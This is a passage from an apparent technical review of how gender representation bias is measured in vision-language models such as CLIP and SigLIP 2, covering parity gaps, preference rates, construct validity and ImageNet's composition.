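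The gap by object class gives the most information about stereotypes but needs a label for each image. ImageNet already has these labels, but a random sample of 8,000 images would contain only about eight from each of its 1,000 classes, so the standard error for a single class could be as high as 0.35. Larger groups such as "tools" would give steadier figures, but gaps can cancel within a group too. "Kitchenware" would have a gap of zero if a model linked carving knives to men and cake tins to women equally strongly.

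### Group parity and individual treatment

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, made the best-known argument that equality between groups can hide unfair treatment within them. Their target was demographic parity, which they call statistical parity. They describe three ways to satisfy it and still treat people unfairly:

- An organisation looks for talent in the same field in two groups, although the most talented members of one group tend to go into a different field. It hires equally from both but picks the wrong people from one.
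- An employer deliberately selects unqualified members of a group, so that their failure seems to justify discrimination later.
- An advertiser shows an advert at equal rates to both groups, but picks people who are likely to be interested from one group and people who are very unlikely to be interested from the other.

Classifier C is closest to the advertising case, which Dwork and colleagues use to show that parity for a whole group does not imply parity for its subsets. C is balanced over all 800 objects but not over the tools or the kitchenware. The mathematics of averages applies to both cases, but the moral argument does not carry over to C, because it concerns injustice to people rather than objects.

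Their alternative is to treat similar individuals similarly. They write this as a Lipschitz condition, which limits how much the output may change when the input changes:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here d(x, y) measures how different two individuals are for the task, M(x) is the classifier's distribution over outcomes for x, and D is a distance between two distributions. If neither a hammer nor a frying pan gives any evidence of gender, d is 0 for this pair, so the classifier must give them identical outputs. Classifiers C and D violate this condition. A classifier that gave "man" 0.9 for every object would satisfy it on the objects but would have a large parity gap.

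A classifier is therefore indifferent if it gives the same output for all images without evidence and its average p("man") over them is one half, because p("man") must then be one half for each image. The parity gap tests only the second requirement. A training loss could instead penalize any deviation from one half on each of these images, which would cover both.

Individual fairness also has a trivial solution. Dwork and colleagues note that a classifier always satisfies their condition if it gives everyone the same distribution over outcomes, as A does. They therefore look for the classifier that satisfies the condition and scores highest on a measure of usefulness. In the example, that measure is accuracy on people, which is why B is preferable to A.

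Group fairness and individual fairness are compatible in principle. *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* (2024) points out that *Fairness Through Awareness*, which researchers mostly cite for individual fairness, also proposes a method for achieving both.

The weak point in this argument is the choice of d. A picture of a hammer arguably holds some evidence for "man", because pictures of hammers more often have captions about men. That evidence concerns who tends to appear near hammers, though, and this picture shows nobody. Whether a model should use the evidence depends partly on what the labels "man" and "woman" are for.

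### Construct validity

Construct validity is social scientists' term for whether a measurement captures the concept it stands for. A construct is something researchers can't observe directly, such as intelligence or socioeconomic status, and have to infer from things they can observe. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought this framework to research on algorithmic fairness. One of their examples is software that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It was supposed to find the patients with the greatest needs, but it predicted their healthcare costs instead. Black patients had lower past costs for the same needs because they had less access to care, and in one such system they made up only 18% of those selected.

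The parity gap uses an average difference in probability to measure indifference. Jacobs and Wallach distinguish reliability, whether repeated measurements agree, from validity, whether they measure what they are meant to. The parity gap is reliable on a sample of 8,000 images, but this doesn't show that an average is the right quantity.

They divide construct validity into seven aspects, several of which bear on the parity gap. The parity gap has face validity, meaning that its results look plausible, because a model that favours "man" on most pictures of objects gets a high value. It does less well on content validity, which requires a measurement to capture the whole concept. One part of content validity is structural validity, which concerns how the measurement combines its components. The components of the parity gap are suitable, but indifference is a property of the output for each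 image, and averaging across images lets one violation offset another.

A measurement has convergent validity if it agrees with other measurements of the same construct. In the example, the parity gap is the same for all four classifiers, while the average absolute gap on objects ranges from 0 to 0.80. Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement between two measures can be falsely reassuring if neither is well validated. Agreement between the parity gap and representation bias would be no evidence of validity, since here one is half the size of the other.

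Discriminant validity asks whether a measurement picks up something other than its construct. The parity gap does, because it also reflects the temperature.

Jacobs and Wallach stress that validity is always a matter of degree and depends on what one wants to measure. They describe group fairness and individual fairness as different understandings of fairness, so a measure of one necessarily lacks content validity as a measure of the other. Similarly, the parity gap is a good measure of a model's average lean between two words on a given set of images, but a poor measure of indifference. Most problems arise when people use it to measure indifference because it measures average lean well.

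### What a large gap still shows

A large parity gap still shows that a classifier is not indifferent between "man" and "woman". The average absolute gap is always at least as large as the parity gap's absolute value, because stereotypes that cancel each other can only shrink the parity gap. Before its correction, D has a parity gap of 0.6 on the 800 objects alone, so its two probabilities must differ by at least 0.6 on average across those objects.

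This holds even if the sample contains some people. In the example, people make up a fifth of the images and can contribute at most 0.2 to the gap, so D's original 0.48 must come at least partly from objects. De Vassimon Manela and colleagues describe the same asymmetry in bias tests generally, which can reveal bias but can't show that a model has none.

The other argument for the parity gap is that it is easy to compute. It needs no labels, only two words and a few thousand images, and it gives one number that researchers can compare across many models. *Fairness Indicators for Systematic Assessments of Visual Feature Extractors* (Goyal, Romero-Soriano and colleagues, 2022) similarly defends standard fairness tests because they make comparisons reproducible and could encourage more researchers to check their models. However, the average absolute gap would be just as easy to compute, because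 it uses the same probabilities.

Goyal and colleagues also warn that people may mistake a benchmark for a definition of fairness and optimise only its few numbers. They expect their own indicators to become unreliable if people do this, because the underlying datasets are small. A larger dataset would not solve this problem for the parity gap, since one constant can bring the gap to zero on a sample of any size. The gap is safer to use as a warning sign in models that have not been tuned to it than as a training target.

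## Two reports from 2025: 100 billion training images, and SigLIP 2

In February 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind published two reports that measure representation bias in much larger models than those of 2024. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* tested whether more training data makes a model less likely to match random images to a male word. The models chose the male word for about 85% of images, regardless of how much data they were trained on. Tschannen and colleagues compared SigLIP with SigLIP 2, which they trained on balanced data, and reported that representation bias fell from 35.5% to 7.3% for one model size. The 85% and the 35.5% describe almost the same bias on different scales, and neither is a parity gap.

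### Training on 1, 10 and 100 billion pairs

For the first report, the researchers collected 100 billion image-text pairs from the web. They removed harmful images and personal information, but did not filter for quality or language or balance the data by gender. They made two smaller datasets by randomly sampling 1% and 10% of the large one. On each dataset, they trained SigLIP models of three sizes, B, L and H, whose image encoders have roughly 90 million, 300 million and 600 million parameters respectively.

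Every model saw 100 billion examples, so the models trained on the smallest dataset went through it 100 times. Differences in results between the datasets therefore reflect how varied the data were, not how long training lasted.

The researchers then counted how often each model scored the label "Male" higher than "Female" on random ImageNet images (the 2024 study had used "man" and "woman"). The table gives this rate.

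| Model size | 1 billion pairs | 10 billion pairs | 100 billion pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 83.2% | 84.5% | 85.2% |
| L | 88.2% | 86.4% | 85.5% |
| H | 86.8% | 85.0% | 86.6% |

All nine models chose "Male" for more than 80% of images. Increasing the training data from 1 billion to 100 billion pairs raised the rate by 2 percentage points in the B models, lowered it by 2.7 in the L models and barely changed it in the H models. Averaged over the three model sizes, the rate was 86.1% for 1 billion pairs, 85.3% for 10 billion and 85.8% for 100 billion. The B models, the smallest, chose "Male" slightly less often than the others, with an average of 84.3%, compared with 86.7% for L and 86.1% for H. There is only one figure for each combination of model size and data size, so differences of two or three points may only reflect chance in training.

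The models were fairly accurate at classifying people's perceived gender. Their error rates, given in an appendix, were 8% to 9% for the B models and 5% to 6% for the L and H models. The larger models were better at telling men from women but chose "Male" just as often for random images.

An L model identified where photographs of household items came from with 41.7% accuracy after training on 100 billion pairs, up from 35.9% with 10 billion. Accuracy in less common languages also improved. But the extra data did not weaken the links between gender and occupation, which the researchers tested by having models choose between two occupations, such as "nurse" and "doctor", for photographs of faces.

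### A preference rate is not a parity gap

The preference rate counts how often the male word wins, while the parity gap also depends on how much it wins by. The two can disagree completely. Suppose a model gives "man" a probability of 0.55 on 90 of 100 images and 0.05 on the other 10. It prefers "man" on 90% of the images, but the average of p("man") is

(90 × 0.55 + 10 × 0.05) / 100 = 0.5

so the parity gap is 0. The reverse is also possible. If p("man") is 0.95 on half of the images and 0.45 on the other half, the preference rate is 50% and the parity gap is +0.4.

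Changing the temperature affects the gap but not the rate, because it never reverses the preference on any image. The table shows the effect on the 100 images from the first example.

| Temperature | p("man") on 90 images | p("man") on 10 images | Parity gap | Preference rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled | 0.53 | 0.19 | −0.02 | 90% |
| Original | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0 | 90% |
| Halved | 0.60 | 0.003 | +0.08 | 90% |
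| One tenth | 0.88 | almost 0 | +0.59 | 90% |

As the temperature approaches zero, every probability approaches 0 or 1, and the parity gap approaches +0.8, the 90% of images where "man" scores higher minus the 10% where "woman" does. The preference rate therefore gives the same information as the parity gap of a model that is always completely confident.

In Alabdulmohsin and colleagues' definition of representation bias, replacing each probability with the model's choice (1 for the preferred word, 0 for the other) turns the average prediction into the preference rate and the bias into the rate's distance from one half. Neither 2025 report explains why it uses choices instead of probabilities. The likely reason is SigLIP's poor calibration, which had already led Alabdulmohsin and colleagues to use choices in another test.

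The preference rate is useful for comparing models, since a SigLIP model cannot look less biased than a CLIP model merely because its scores are flatter. But the rate doesn't measure how strong a preference is. A model that gave "man" 0.501 on every image would have a preference rate of 100%, even though its scores for "man" and "woman" would be almost equal.

A high rate is therefore weaker evidence against indifference than a large parity gap. A large gap means the two probabilities differ by at least that much on average, but a rate of 85% is possible even if they are almost equal on every image. Such a rate does show that the preferences mostly point the same way, because if they were small and unrelated, about half would favour each word. But a small shift in the vector for "Male" could tip thousands of nearly tied images at once.

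Like the parity gap, the rate can also hide opposite stereotypes that cancel each other.

### Why more of the same data did not help

The 1 billion and 10 billion pairs were random samples of the 100 billion, so all three datasets had nearly the same proportions of men and women, overall and alongside particular objects. Suppose 60% of the people pictured with cars on the web are men. In a random sample of 10,000 such people, the share of men will usually be within one percentage point of 60%, and in a sample of a million, within a tenth of a point. A larger sample estimates the 60% more precisely but doesn't move the share closer to 50%.

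Extra data can supply what a smaller dataset lacks, such as enough examples of a rare language. Telugu made up less than 0.04% of the 100 billion pairs. The association between cars and men is common enough that a model can learn it from a small fraction of the data.

Google has not released the dataset, so outsiders cannot count the men and women in it. The closest public evidence comes from *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, which covers a web dataset used to train several open CLIP models. The paper used a detector and then a classifier to label the perceived gender of about 200 million people in 108 million images. Two people checked a sample of 648 images and found no cases in which the classifier had confused men with women, though it sometimes inferred a gender from clothing when most of the person was hidden.

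About 42% of the detected people were perceived as men and 35% as women. The rest were unclear or in boxes that contained both. Men therefore made up about 55% of those with a clear label. According to the audit, this imbalance explains why CLIP models treat men as the default gender.

An imbalance of 55 to 45 could produce a preference rate of 85%, because counting choices can exaggerate a small imbalance. If a model gave "Male" a probability of 0.55 on every image without people, its parity gap would be only 0.1, but its preference rate would be 100%.

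This arithmetic shows that a small imbalance could be enough, but models may not work this way. Contrastive training does not directly teach a model how common men are. In theory, the ideal score for a picture and a text reflects how much more often they occur together than they would by chance, so how common each one is cancels out. The proportions of men and women near particular objects may therefore matter more than the proportions in the whole dataset.

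The audit measured how closely a model's gender associations follow such proportions. It used thousands of words for kinds of people, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner". For each word, the researchers took the pictures that had the word in their captions and showed only men or only women, and calculated the share that showed women. Then, in a CLIP model trained on the same dataset, they measured how much more similar the word's vector was to pictures of women than to pictures of men.

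For the larger of two word lists, a linear fit explained 57% to 71% of the variation in the model's associations, with the highest figure when the test pictures came from LAION-400M itself. Eleven other CLIP models showed the same pattern, and for two versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on similar data, the fit explained about 64%. If most of a model's bias follows from proportions in its data, a random sample with the same proportions should produce about the same bias, as it did for the models trained on 1, 10 and 100 billion pairs.

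This argument has two gaps. The audit tested words for people against pictures of people, while the preference rate comes from two gender words and mostly pictures of objects. Also, about a third of the variation remained unexplained, and curved fits explained only one to three percentage points more. The researchers suggest that some of the rest comes from indirect links, in which a word takes on an association from words that often appear with it. Indirect links may matter more for random ImageNet images, since many of the objects in them rarely appear with people.

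The direct links also don't always follow familiar stereotypes. The audit identified the topics most strongly tied to descriptions of men and women in each perceived ethnic group. The top topics included auto racing for white men and flowers for white women, but they also included Asian car brands for East Asian women. A model could therefore learn different associations for different kinds of car.

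### SigLIP 2 and the three scales

Tschannen and colleagues used the 2024 balancing method to filter the training data for SigLIP 2. Their main comparison uses the L/16 versions of SigLIP and SigLIP 2, which are size L and divide images of 256 by 256 pixels into patches 16 pixels wide. They report a representation bias of 35.5% for SigLIP and 7.3% for SigLIP 2.

They explain that the older model prefers "men" to "women" for more than 85.5% of random images, so the 35.5 is the preference rate minus 50. If r is the preference rate in percent, there are three ways to report the same result:

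- the rate itself, r
- its distance from an even split, |r − 50|
- the male share minus the female share, r − (100 − r) = 2(r − 50)

| Preference rate (0 to 100) | Distance from 50 (0 to 50) | Male share minus female share (−100 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 57.3% | 7.3 | 14.6 |
| 85.5% | 35.5 | 71 |
| 100% | 50 | 100 |

A score of 35.5% means that the shares of images matched to men and to women differ by 71 percentage points, not 35.5. The maximum on this scale is 50, so SigLIP was already at about seven tenths of the largest possible bias. The report on 100 billion pairs gives preference rates in its main table and lists the same nine results on another scale in its appendix, where they range from 33.15 to 38.18.

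The scale also affects how large an improvement sounds. A drop from 35.5 to 7.3 is a 79% reduction, but the same change expressed as 85.5% to 57.3% is a 33% reduction. The 79% figure is more meaningful because zero on its scale means an even split.

Converting the result to a distance from 50 removes its direction, so 7.3 could mean that SigLIP 2 prefers "men" for 57.3% of images or for 42.7%. Tschannen and colleagues state the direction only for the older model. A remaining lean towards men seems more likely, but the figures would be the same if the balancing had overshot and produced an equal lean towards women.

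The full results, as distances from 50, are below. The So400m size has about 400 million parameters, and the g size has about 1 billion. A dash means the report gives no figure.

| Size and patch width | Image width in pixels | SigLIP | SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B/32 | 256 | – | 16.6 |
| B/16 | 224 | 36.6 | 17.2 |
| B/16 | 256 | 35.6 | 19.4 |
| B/16 | 384 | 35.8 | 18.0 |
| B/16 | 512 | 35.4 | 20.0 |
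| L/16 | 256 | 35.5 | 7.3 |
| L/16 | 384 | 34.8 | 6.6 |
| L/16 | 512 | – | 6.8 |
| So400m/14 | 224 | 33.3 | 7.4 |
| So400m/14 | 384 | 33.9 | 7.5 |
| So400m/16 | 256 | 37.3 (multilingual) | 7.2 |
| So400m/16 | 384 | – | 11.0 |
| So400m/16 | 512 | – | 10.8 |
| g/16 | 256 | – | 7.9 |
| g/16 | 384 | – | 4.9 |

The older models have preference rates of 83.3% to 87.3%, almost the same range as the nine models trained on unbalanced data in the other report. Every SigLIP 2 model has a rate well below that of every older model, though the improvement is smallest in the B size.

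### Whether balancing caused the drop

Tschannen and colleagues changed much more than the balance of the data, and they do not report a SigLIP 2 model trained without the balancing filter. The drop therefore can't be attributed to balancing from their comparison alone. The other changes were:

- The training data came 90% from English web pages and 10% from pages in other languages.
- A new multilingual tokenizer, which splits text into the units that the model reads, also converted everything to lower case.
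- A text decoder attached to the image encoder learned to write captions and to locate the things they mention.
- In the last fifth of training, the image encoder also learned to match its output for part of an image to its output for the whole, and to fill in hidden patches.
- The B models went through an extra stage at the end, in which a larger model helped to choose their training examples.

Some of these are unlikely causes. The multilingual version of the original SigLIP has a bias of 37.3, the highest in the table, so adding other languages does not seem to reduce the bias. The models trained on up to 100 billion pairs also had multilingual data and a multilingual tokenizer, and they still chose "Male" about 85% of the time. The extra stage can't explain the results for the larger models, which did not go through it.

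The new training objectives are harder to rule out, because they could all change where image vectors lie relative to the vectors for "men" and "women", and a small change can have a large effect on the preference rate. The objectives added in the last fifth of training use no words. Learning to write web captions does, but it would expose the image encoder to the same associations between gender and objects, so there is no obvious reason for it to reduce the bias.

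The best evidence for balancing comes from the 2024 experiments, in which Alabdulmohsin and colleagues changed only the data and found a consistently smaller parity gap. Their CLIP models were much smaller than most SigLIP 2 models, and the experiments measured average probabilities instead of choices. The results therefore support the claim that balancing reduces the gap in SigLIP 2, but they don't show by how much.

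Another result in the SigLIP 2 report points to balancing. Tschannen and colleagues measured how much accuracy on household objects differs between photographs from richer and poorer homes. With the new recipe, the difference for the L model at 256 pixels hardly changed, from 32.0 to 31.1 percentage points. If the recipe had made the model fairer in general, one might expect a clearer improvement on this measure, but the large change was in the quantity that the balancing targeted.

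Balancing is therefore probably the main cause, although its exact share is unknown. Training one SigLIP 2 model with the filter and one without it, keeping everything else the same, would test this directly.

Even if balancing did cause the drop, it may have acted like the correction to classifier D, which removed the parity gap without changing how the model ranked objects. Suppose for simplicity that the difference between an image's scores for "men" and "women" is normally distributed across images. A preference rate of 85.5% then means the average difference is 1.06 standard deviations above zero, and a rate of 57.3% means it is 0.18 above zero. Lowering every image's score for "men" by 0.88 of these standard deviations would account for the whole improvement.

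The results in the SigLIP 2 report do not distinguish such a uniform shift from weaker associations. The filter was also meant to remove links between gender and occupation, but the report gives no results for association bias. This matters because in 2024 a short period of training on balanced data reduced the parity gap much more than association bias. The weights of both SigLIP generations are public, so other researchers could compare them class by class on ImageNet to check for a uniform shift.

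### Whether larger models have less bias

Tschannen and colleagues write that larger models tend to have less representation bias than smaller ones, "in agreement with the earlier findings" of the 2024 study. In SigLIP 2, representation bias is 16.6 to 20.0 for the B models and 4.9 to 11.0 for the larger models. But the 2024 study only weakly supports a general rule, because it compared just two sizes, both small by SigLIP 2's standards, and its text does not mention an effect of size on the parity gap.

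The other results from 2025 hardly support the rule either. In the original SigLIP, average bias fell from 35.9 for the B/16 models to 35.2 for L and 33.6 for the English So400m models. That is a drop of about two points while model size more than quadrupled, and the multilingual So400m model reversed it. Among the models trained on 1 to 100 billion pairs, bias was slightly higher in the two larger sizes.

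Within SigLIP 2, the difference is almost entirely between the B models and all the others. The average is 6.9 for L, 8.8 for So400m and 6.4 for g, so there is no steady decline from about 300 million to 1 billion parameters. Differences of a few points probably mean little here. The five So400m models range from 7.2 to 11.0, although they differ only in the last 5% of their training, when the researchers adapted them to different image and patch sizes.

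Unlike the larger models, the B models also trained on 4 billion more examples after the main 40 billion. For this stage, Tschannen and colleagues took a So400m model, trained it further on a separate collection of high-quality data, and used it as a teacher. At each step, the teacher and the smaller model both scored a large batch of examples, and the smaller model trained on those that seemed most useful. The B/16 models used half of each batch and the B/32 model used a quarter.

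This selection could have undone some of the balancing because the examples were scored without regard to gender. Even if the large batches were balanced, the chosen examples may not have been. The extra stage made up about 9% of the B models' training, and Alabdulmohsin and colleagues had found that the last 10% of training can largely determine the parity gap.

Two details make this explanation less certain. The extra stage used a learning rate one hundredth of the earlier maximum, so it may have changed the models less than its length suggests. The B/32 model, which had the strictest selection, also has the lowest bias of the B models, although its larger patches could also have affected the result.

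Model size could still matter when the training data is balanced. Larger models may reproduce the statistics of their training data more closely, which would preserve the lean towards men on unbalanced data and help remove it on balanced data. This would explain why size makes a difference in SigLIP 2 and almost none in the models trained on unbalanced data.

The two explanations could be tested without training new models. SigLIP 2 includes a variant called NaFlex, which accepts images of different shapes and comes in sizes B and So400m. Neither NaFlex model went through the extra stage. If the B model had a much higher preference rate than the So400m model, size would be the better explanation, but if the rates were similar, the extra stage would be more likely. Tschannen and colleagues report the accuracy of both NaFlex models but not their representation bias.

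Other kinds of bias do not reliably shrink with model size. In their 2026 comparison of 194 public models, Sarridis and colleagues found that the correlation between a model's size and its accuracy on the worst-performing group was 0.48 when gender was a misleading clue to hair colour, but only 0.05 when both the background and a nearby object were misleading clues to the type of car. On the car test, the B/16 version of SigLIP 2 at 256 pixels was 82.4% accurate on its worst group and the L/16 version only 34.4%, even though the L/16 version has much lower representation bias. The comparison included both generations of SigLIP, but they did not measure the models' preferences between gender words on random images.

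## What a random ImageNet image contains

ImageNet's creators chose 1,000 kinds of things and then searched the internet for pictures of each, so each of 120 dog breeds appears about as often as hammers or goldfish. A random ImageNet image is therefore not representative of photographs in general. Some of the images also show people, and for those a model should not score "man" and "woman" equally.

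### A list of 1,000 classes

The full ImageNet collection has 14.2 million images of 21,841 concepts, but the gender tests use a smaller version that its makers prepared for a yearly competition. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers chose the competition's 1,000 classes. In 2010 they drew concepts at random from the full collection and removed obscure ones by hand. They changed 321 classes in 2011, partly to drop concepts that are hard to locate in a picture, such as "New Zealand beach". In 2012 they replaced another 90 classes with dog breeds to test whether programs could tell very similar things apart, and the list stayed the same after that.

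*Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) describes the classes as a mix of animals, plants, foods, tools and environments such as valleys. In *Towards Fairer Datasets*, Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019) point out that only three are kinds of people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player.

The classes are nearly equal in size. Each has between 732 and 1,300 of the 1,281,167 training images, exactly 50 of the 50,000 validation images and 100 of the 100,000 test images. A random sample of 8,000 images from any of these sets will contain about eight images per class and about 960 images of dogs. *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet* (Yang, Yau and colleagues, 2021) lists 49 classes of clothing, 44 of wheeled vehicles and 26 of musical instruments, so dogs are about as common as clothes, vehicles and instruments together.

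ImageNet's makers entered the name of each class into several search engines, in English, Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Paid workers then checked that each picture showed the right object, regardless of what else was in it. A picture of a barber's chair can therefore also show a barber and a customer. Asano, Rupprecht and colleagues (2021), in *PASS*, name the search engines and the choice of 1,000 labels as the main sources of bias in ImageNet. In the gender test, the search engines affect which pictures of hammers are included, and the list of labels determines how much hammers count toward the average predictions.

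### How many images show people

In the most careful count of faces in ImageNet, Yang and colleagues ran Amazon's face detector on all 1,431,093 images and had crowd workers correct the results. They found 562,626 faces in 243,198 images (17%). This is more than Alabdulmohsin and colleagues suggest when they write that benchmarks like ImageNet contain "few (if any) human images".

The share of images that show a face varies greatly by class. It is 97.5% for bridegrooms and 0.1% for the rock beauty, a saltwater fish. It is more than half in 106 classes. Among broader groups, the share is 59% for clothing, 48% for musical instruments, 35% for wheeled vehicles, and less than 2% each for birds and insects.

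In 50 pictures of gorillas, the detector reported 32 human faces that weren't there, and crowd workers reduced this to 7. Yang and colleagues also checked 20 classes in which they expected the most mistakes. After correction, these had on average 1.25 false faces and 0.95 missed faces per 50 images.

Prabhu and Birhane (2020), in *Large image datasets*, used only automatic tools and detected people in just 83,436 training and validation images, about 6% of the total. They report a prevalence of 7.6%, but that is the number of people detected, 101,070, divided by the number of images. The 17% figure is more reliable because people checked it. It may still be slightly low because it leaves out anyone seen only from behind or as a pair of hands, so one fifth is a reasonable round estimate.

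Ordinary photographs show people more often than ImageNet images do. Asano and colleagues built PASS, a collection of pictures without people, from a random set of Flickr photographs. They had about 10 million after removing damaged files, and 6 million after also removing those in which software detected a face or body, so roughly 40% seemed to show someone.

The share for COCO, also about 40%, comes from its captions. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues searched them for words such as "man", "mom" and "groom", but the search also wrongly matched a cat that "grooms itself" and two pets sharing a "moment". Captions can also leave out people in the background, so the true share could be higher or lower. Still, ImageNet clearly has a smaller share of images with people than COCO or Flickr.

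### Men and women in the images

*Auditing ImageNet* (Dulhanty and Wong, 2019) was the first published audit of gender in the competition dataset. One program found faces in the training images, and another estimated the gender of each face, classifying 41.62% of the faces as female.

Several of the classes with the highest share of men were fish, such as barracouta (94%) and tench (92%), presumably because anglers pose with their catch. Others were related to sports or weapons, including rugby balls (92%), bulletproof vests (89%) and assault rifles (88%). The classes with the highest share of women were mostly underwear, swimwear and other clothing, but they also included golden retrievers (88%), cocker spaniels (84%) and Maltese dogs (82%).

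The results for dogs may be partly due to detection errors. Yang and colleagues checked Amazon's detector and found 20 false human faces in 50 pictures of Bernese mountain dogs and 12 in 50 pictures of Irish setters. Dulhanty and Wong used a different detector, but nobody corrected its output, so it may have labeled some golden retrievers as women.

A year later, Prabhu and Birhane used different software and counted 73,746 men and 26,840 women, so about 27% of the people counted were women. The table compares the three audits.

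| Audit | Method | People or faces found | Share of images with people | Share of women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dulhanty and Wong, 2019 | automatic | 132,201 | – | 42% |
| Prabhu and Birhane, 2020 | automatic | 101,070 | 6% | 27% |
| Yang and colleagues, 2021 | automatic, with human correction | 562,626 | 17% | – |

Prabhu and Birhane compared their results with those of the 2019 audit class by class. The two sets of software gave similar counts of the people in each class (a correlation of 0.97), but their results matched less closely on whether those people were mostly men or mostly women (0.72).

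Some patterns fit familiar stereotypes. Prabhu and Birhane used the gender scores from the 2019 audit and found the strongest lean towards women in pictures of people with harps, cellos, oboes, flutes and violins, and the strongest lean towards men in pictures with drums, banjos, trombones, trumpets and saxophones.

The overall share of women is harder to pin down, because the software makes more mistakes on women than on men. Dulhanty and Wong tested their gender model on a set of labelled faces, and it was right for 94.15% of the men and 88.04% of the women. Suppose it made errors at the same rates on ImageNet, and let w be the true share of women. Then

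0.8804 × w + 0.0585 × (1 − w) = 0.4162

which gives a w of about 0.435. On a second test set, with balanced gender and skin types, the model was right for every man but for only 83.57% of the women. Those error rates would put the share of women in ImageNet at about 50%. The model did worst on women with darker skin, with an average accuracy of 69%.

Dulhanty and Wong acknowledge that these errors bias their annotations and present the audit as a baseline for better audits. Newer software could give a more accurate count from the same images, but this would still mean checking one model's judgements of gender against another's. The evidence so far suggests that men appear in ImageNet somewhat more often than women, though the margin is uncertain.

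### Separating people from everything else

A parity gap on ImageNet mixes two quantities. Let q be the share of images that show people. Then

gap = q × (gap on images with people) + (1 − q) × (gap on the rest)

The formula also works for preference rates if one converts them into the male share minus the female share. Indifference concerns only the gap on images without people. On images with people, a model that always recognises perceived gender should have a gap equal to the share of those images showing men minus the share showing women, assuming for simplicity that each image shows people of only one gender.

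Suppose that 20% of the images show people, that 58% of these show men, and that the model labels everyone correctly. The gap on images with people is then 0.58 − 0.42 = 0.16, which adds 0.2 × 0.16, or about 0.03, to the total. If the share of men were 73%, as Prabhu and Birhane counted, it would add about 0.09. So even if the model's average "man" and "woman" predictions were equal on all other images, it would have a small positive gap on ImageNet.

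Images that contain people cannot account for the large gaps of models trained on unbalanced data. The report on 100 billion pairs gives a preference rate of 85.5% for its L model with the most data, which corresponds to a gap of 0.71. As in the example of classifier D, the fifth of the images that contain people can add at most 0.2 to the gap. The other 80% must add at least the remaining 0.51, so the average gap on those images is at least 0.51/0.8, or 0.64.

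The gap on images without people is probably larger than the gap on the whole sample. If the model recognises people correctly and they add only 0.03 to the overall gap, the gap on the remaining images is 0.68/0.8, or 0.85. The model would then choose "Male" for about 92% of those images, and the overall gap would understate its bias.

With more people in the sample, a biased model can even get a perfect score. Imagine a collection, perhaps from a fashion website, in which 40% of the images show people and 80% of those people are women. A model that recognises everyone correctly has a gap of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on these images. If its gap on the rest is 0.4, the total is

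0.4 × (−0.6) + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0

The model leans clearly towards "man" on images without people, and its correct answers about women hide this.

The gap on images with people always lies between −1 and 1. Someone who knows only the total and the share of images with people can therefore still work out a range for the gap on the rest:

| Share of images with people | Gap on the rest if the total is 0 | Gap on the rest if the total is 0.71 |
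|---|---|---|
| 6% | −0.06 to 0.06 | 0.69 to 0.82 |
| 17% | −0.20 to 0.20 | 0.65 to 1 |
| 40% | −0.67 to 0.67 | 0.52 to 1 |

ImageNet's low share of people is therefore an advantage for this test, especially when the gap is large. Small gaps are harder to interpret. If 17% of the images show people, those images alone could in principle produce a gap of 0.15, which is about the size of the gap that remains in the L version of SigLIP 2.

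### Sampling error

For a preference rate r measured on n images, the standard error is

√(r × (1 − r) / n)

For a rate of 85.5% and the 2024 study's 8,000 images, the standard error is 0.39 percentage points. The 95% margin is about twice that, ±0.8 points, so the rate for all of ImageNet would probably be between 84.7% and 86.3%.

The margin for the difference between two models with similar rates is about ±1.1 points if each is tested on its own random sample. It is usually smaller if both are tested on the same 8,000 images, because an unusual sample then affects both in a similar way.

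These margins cover only sampling error, which is how much the result would vary with a different set of 8,000 ImageNet images. Researchers could remove this error by running the model on every ImageNet image. They would then know the exact preference rate for ImageNet, but no more than before about how the model treats street scenes, X-rays or holiday photographs.

The formula also counts each image as a separate piece of evidence. This is correct for a question about ImageNet, but not for one about objects in general. If a model scores one picture of a tench higher for "Male", it will probably do the same for the next seven, since they show the same kind of fish and often an angler too. The eight pictures together therefore provide little evidence about how the model treats other objects.

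Survey researchers have a standard correction for such clusters. If each class supplies m images, and ρ is the correlation between the model's choices on two images of the same class, the variance grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is 8. If the model always made the same choice within a class, ρ would be 1, and 8,000 images would give only as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. The margin would grow from ±0.8 to ±2.2 points. With a ρ of 0.5, it would be ±1.6 points.

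Even the wider margin is too narrow for a claim about objects in general. The organisers filtered the 1,000 classes by hand and deliberately added dogs, but the margin is calculated as if the classes were a random sample of all kinds of things. The calculation also counts cocker spaniels and golden retrievers as unrelated kinds.

### Other class weights and other datasets

Changing the list of classes could change the result by much more than the sampling error. In 2012 the organisers replaced 90 classes, 9% of the total, with dog breeds, for reasons unrelated to gender. In the extreme case, if a model predicted "Male" for every picture of these dogs and for none of the pictures they replaced, the swap alone would raise its preference rate by 9 percentage points. The real effect is probably far smaller, but it could still exceed the sampling error of 0.8 points.

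Class weights also determine which stereotypes cancel. Take a model with a gap of +0.6 on wheeled vehicles, −0.6 on clothing and 0 on everything else. ImageNet has 44 classes of vehicles and 49 of clothing, so the total is

0.044 × 0.6 − 0.049 × 0.6 = −0.003

The same model would have a gap of +0.15 on a collection of street photographs with 30% vehicles and 5% clothing. It looks unbiased on ImageNet only because ImageNet happens to have about as many clothing classes as vehicle classes.

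In other research, changing the test images has changed which models look better. Sarridis and colleagues compared models that differed only in size. The larger model was more accurate on ImageNet in 25 of 26 comparisons, by 2.6 percentage points on average. But on two datasets with misleading clues, larger models were on average slightly or clearly worse for the group they classified least accurately. These results concern accuracy, not the parity gap, but they are a reason to repeat the gender test on other images before drawing conclusions about a model.

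COCO would make a very different test because it has more people and shows women and men in different surroundings. *REVISE* found that women in COCO appear more often indoors, with furniture and appliances, and men more often outdoors, with vehicles and sports equipment. The parity gap on COCO would depend heavily on how many men and women are in the photos and how well the model recognises them.

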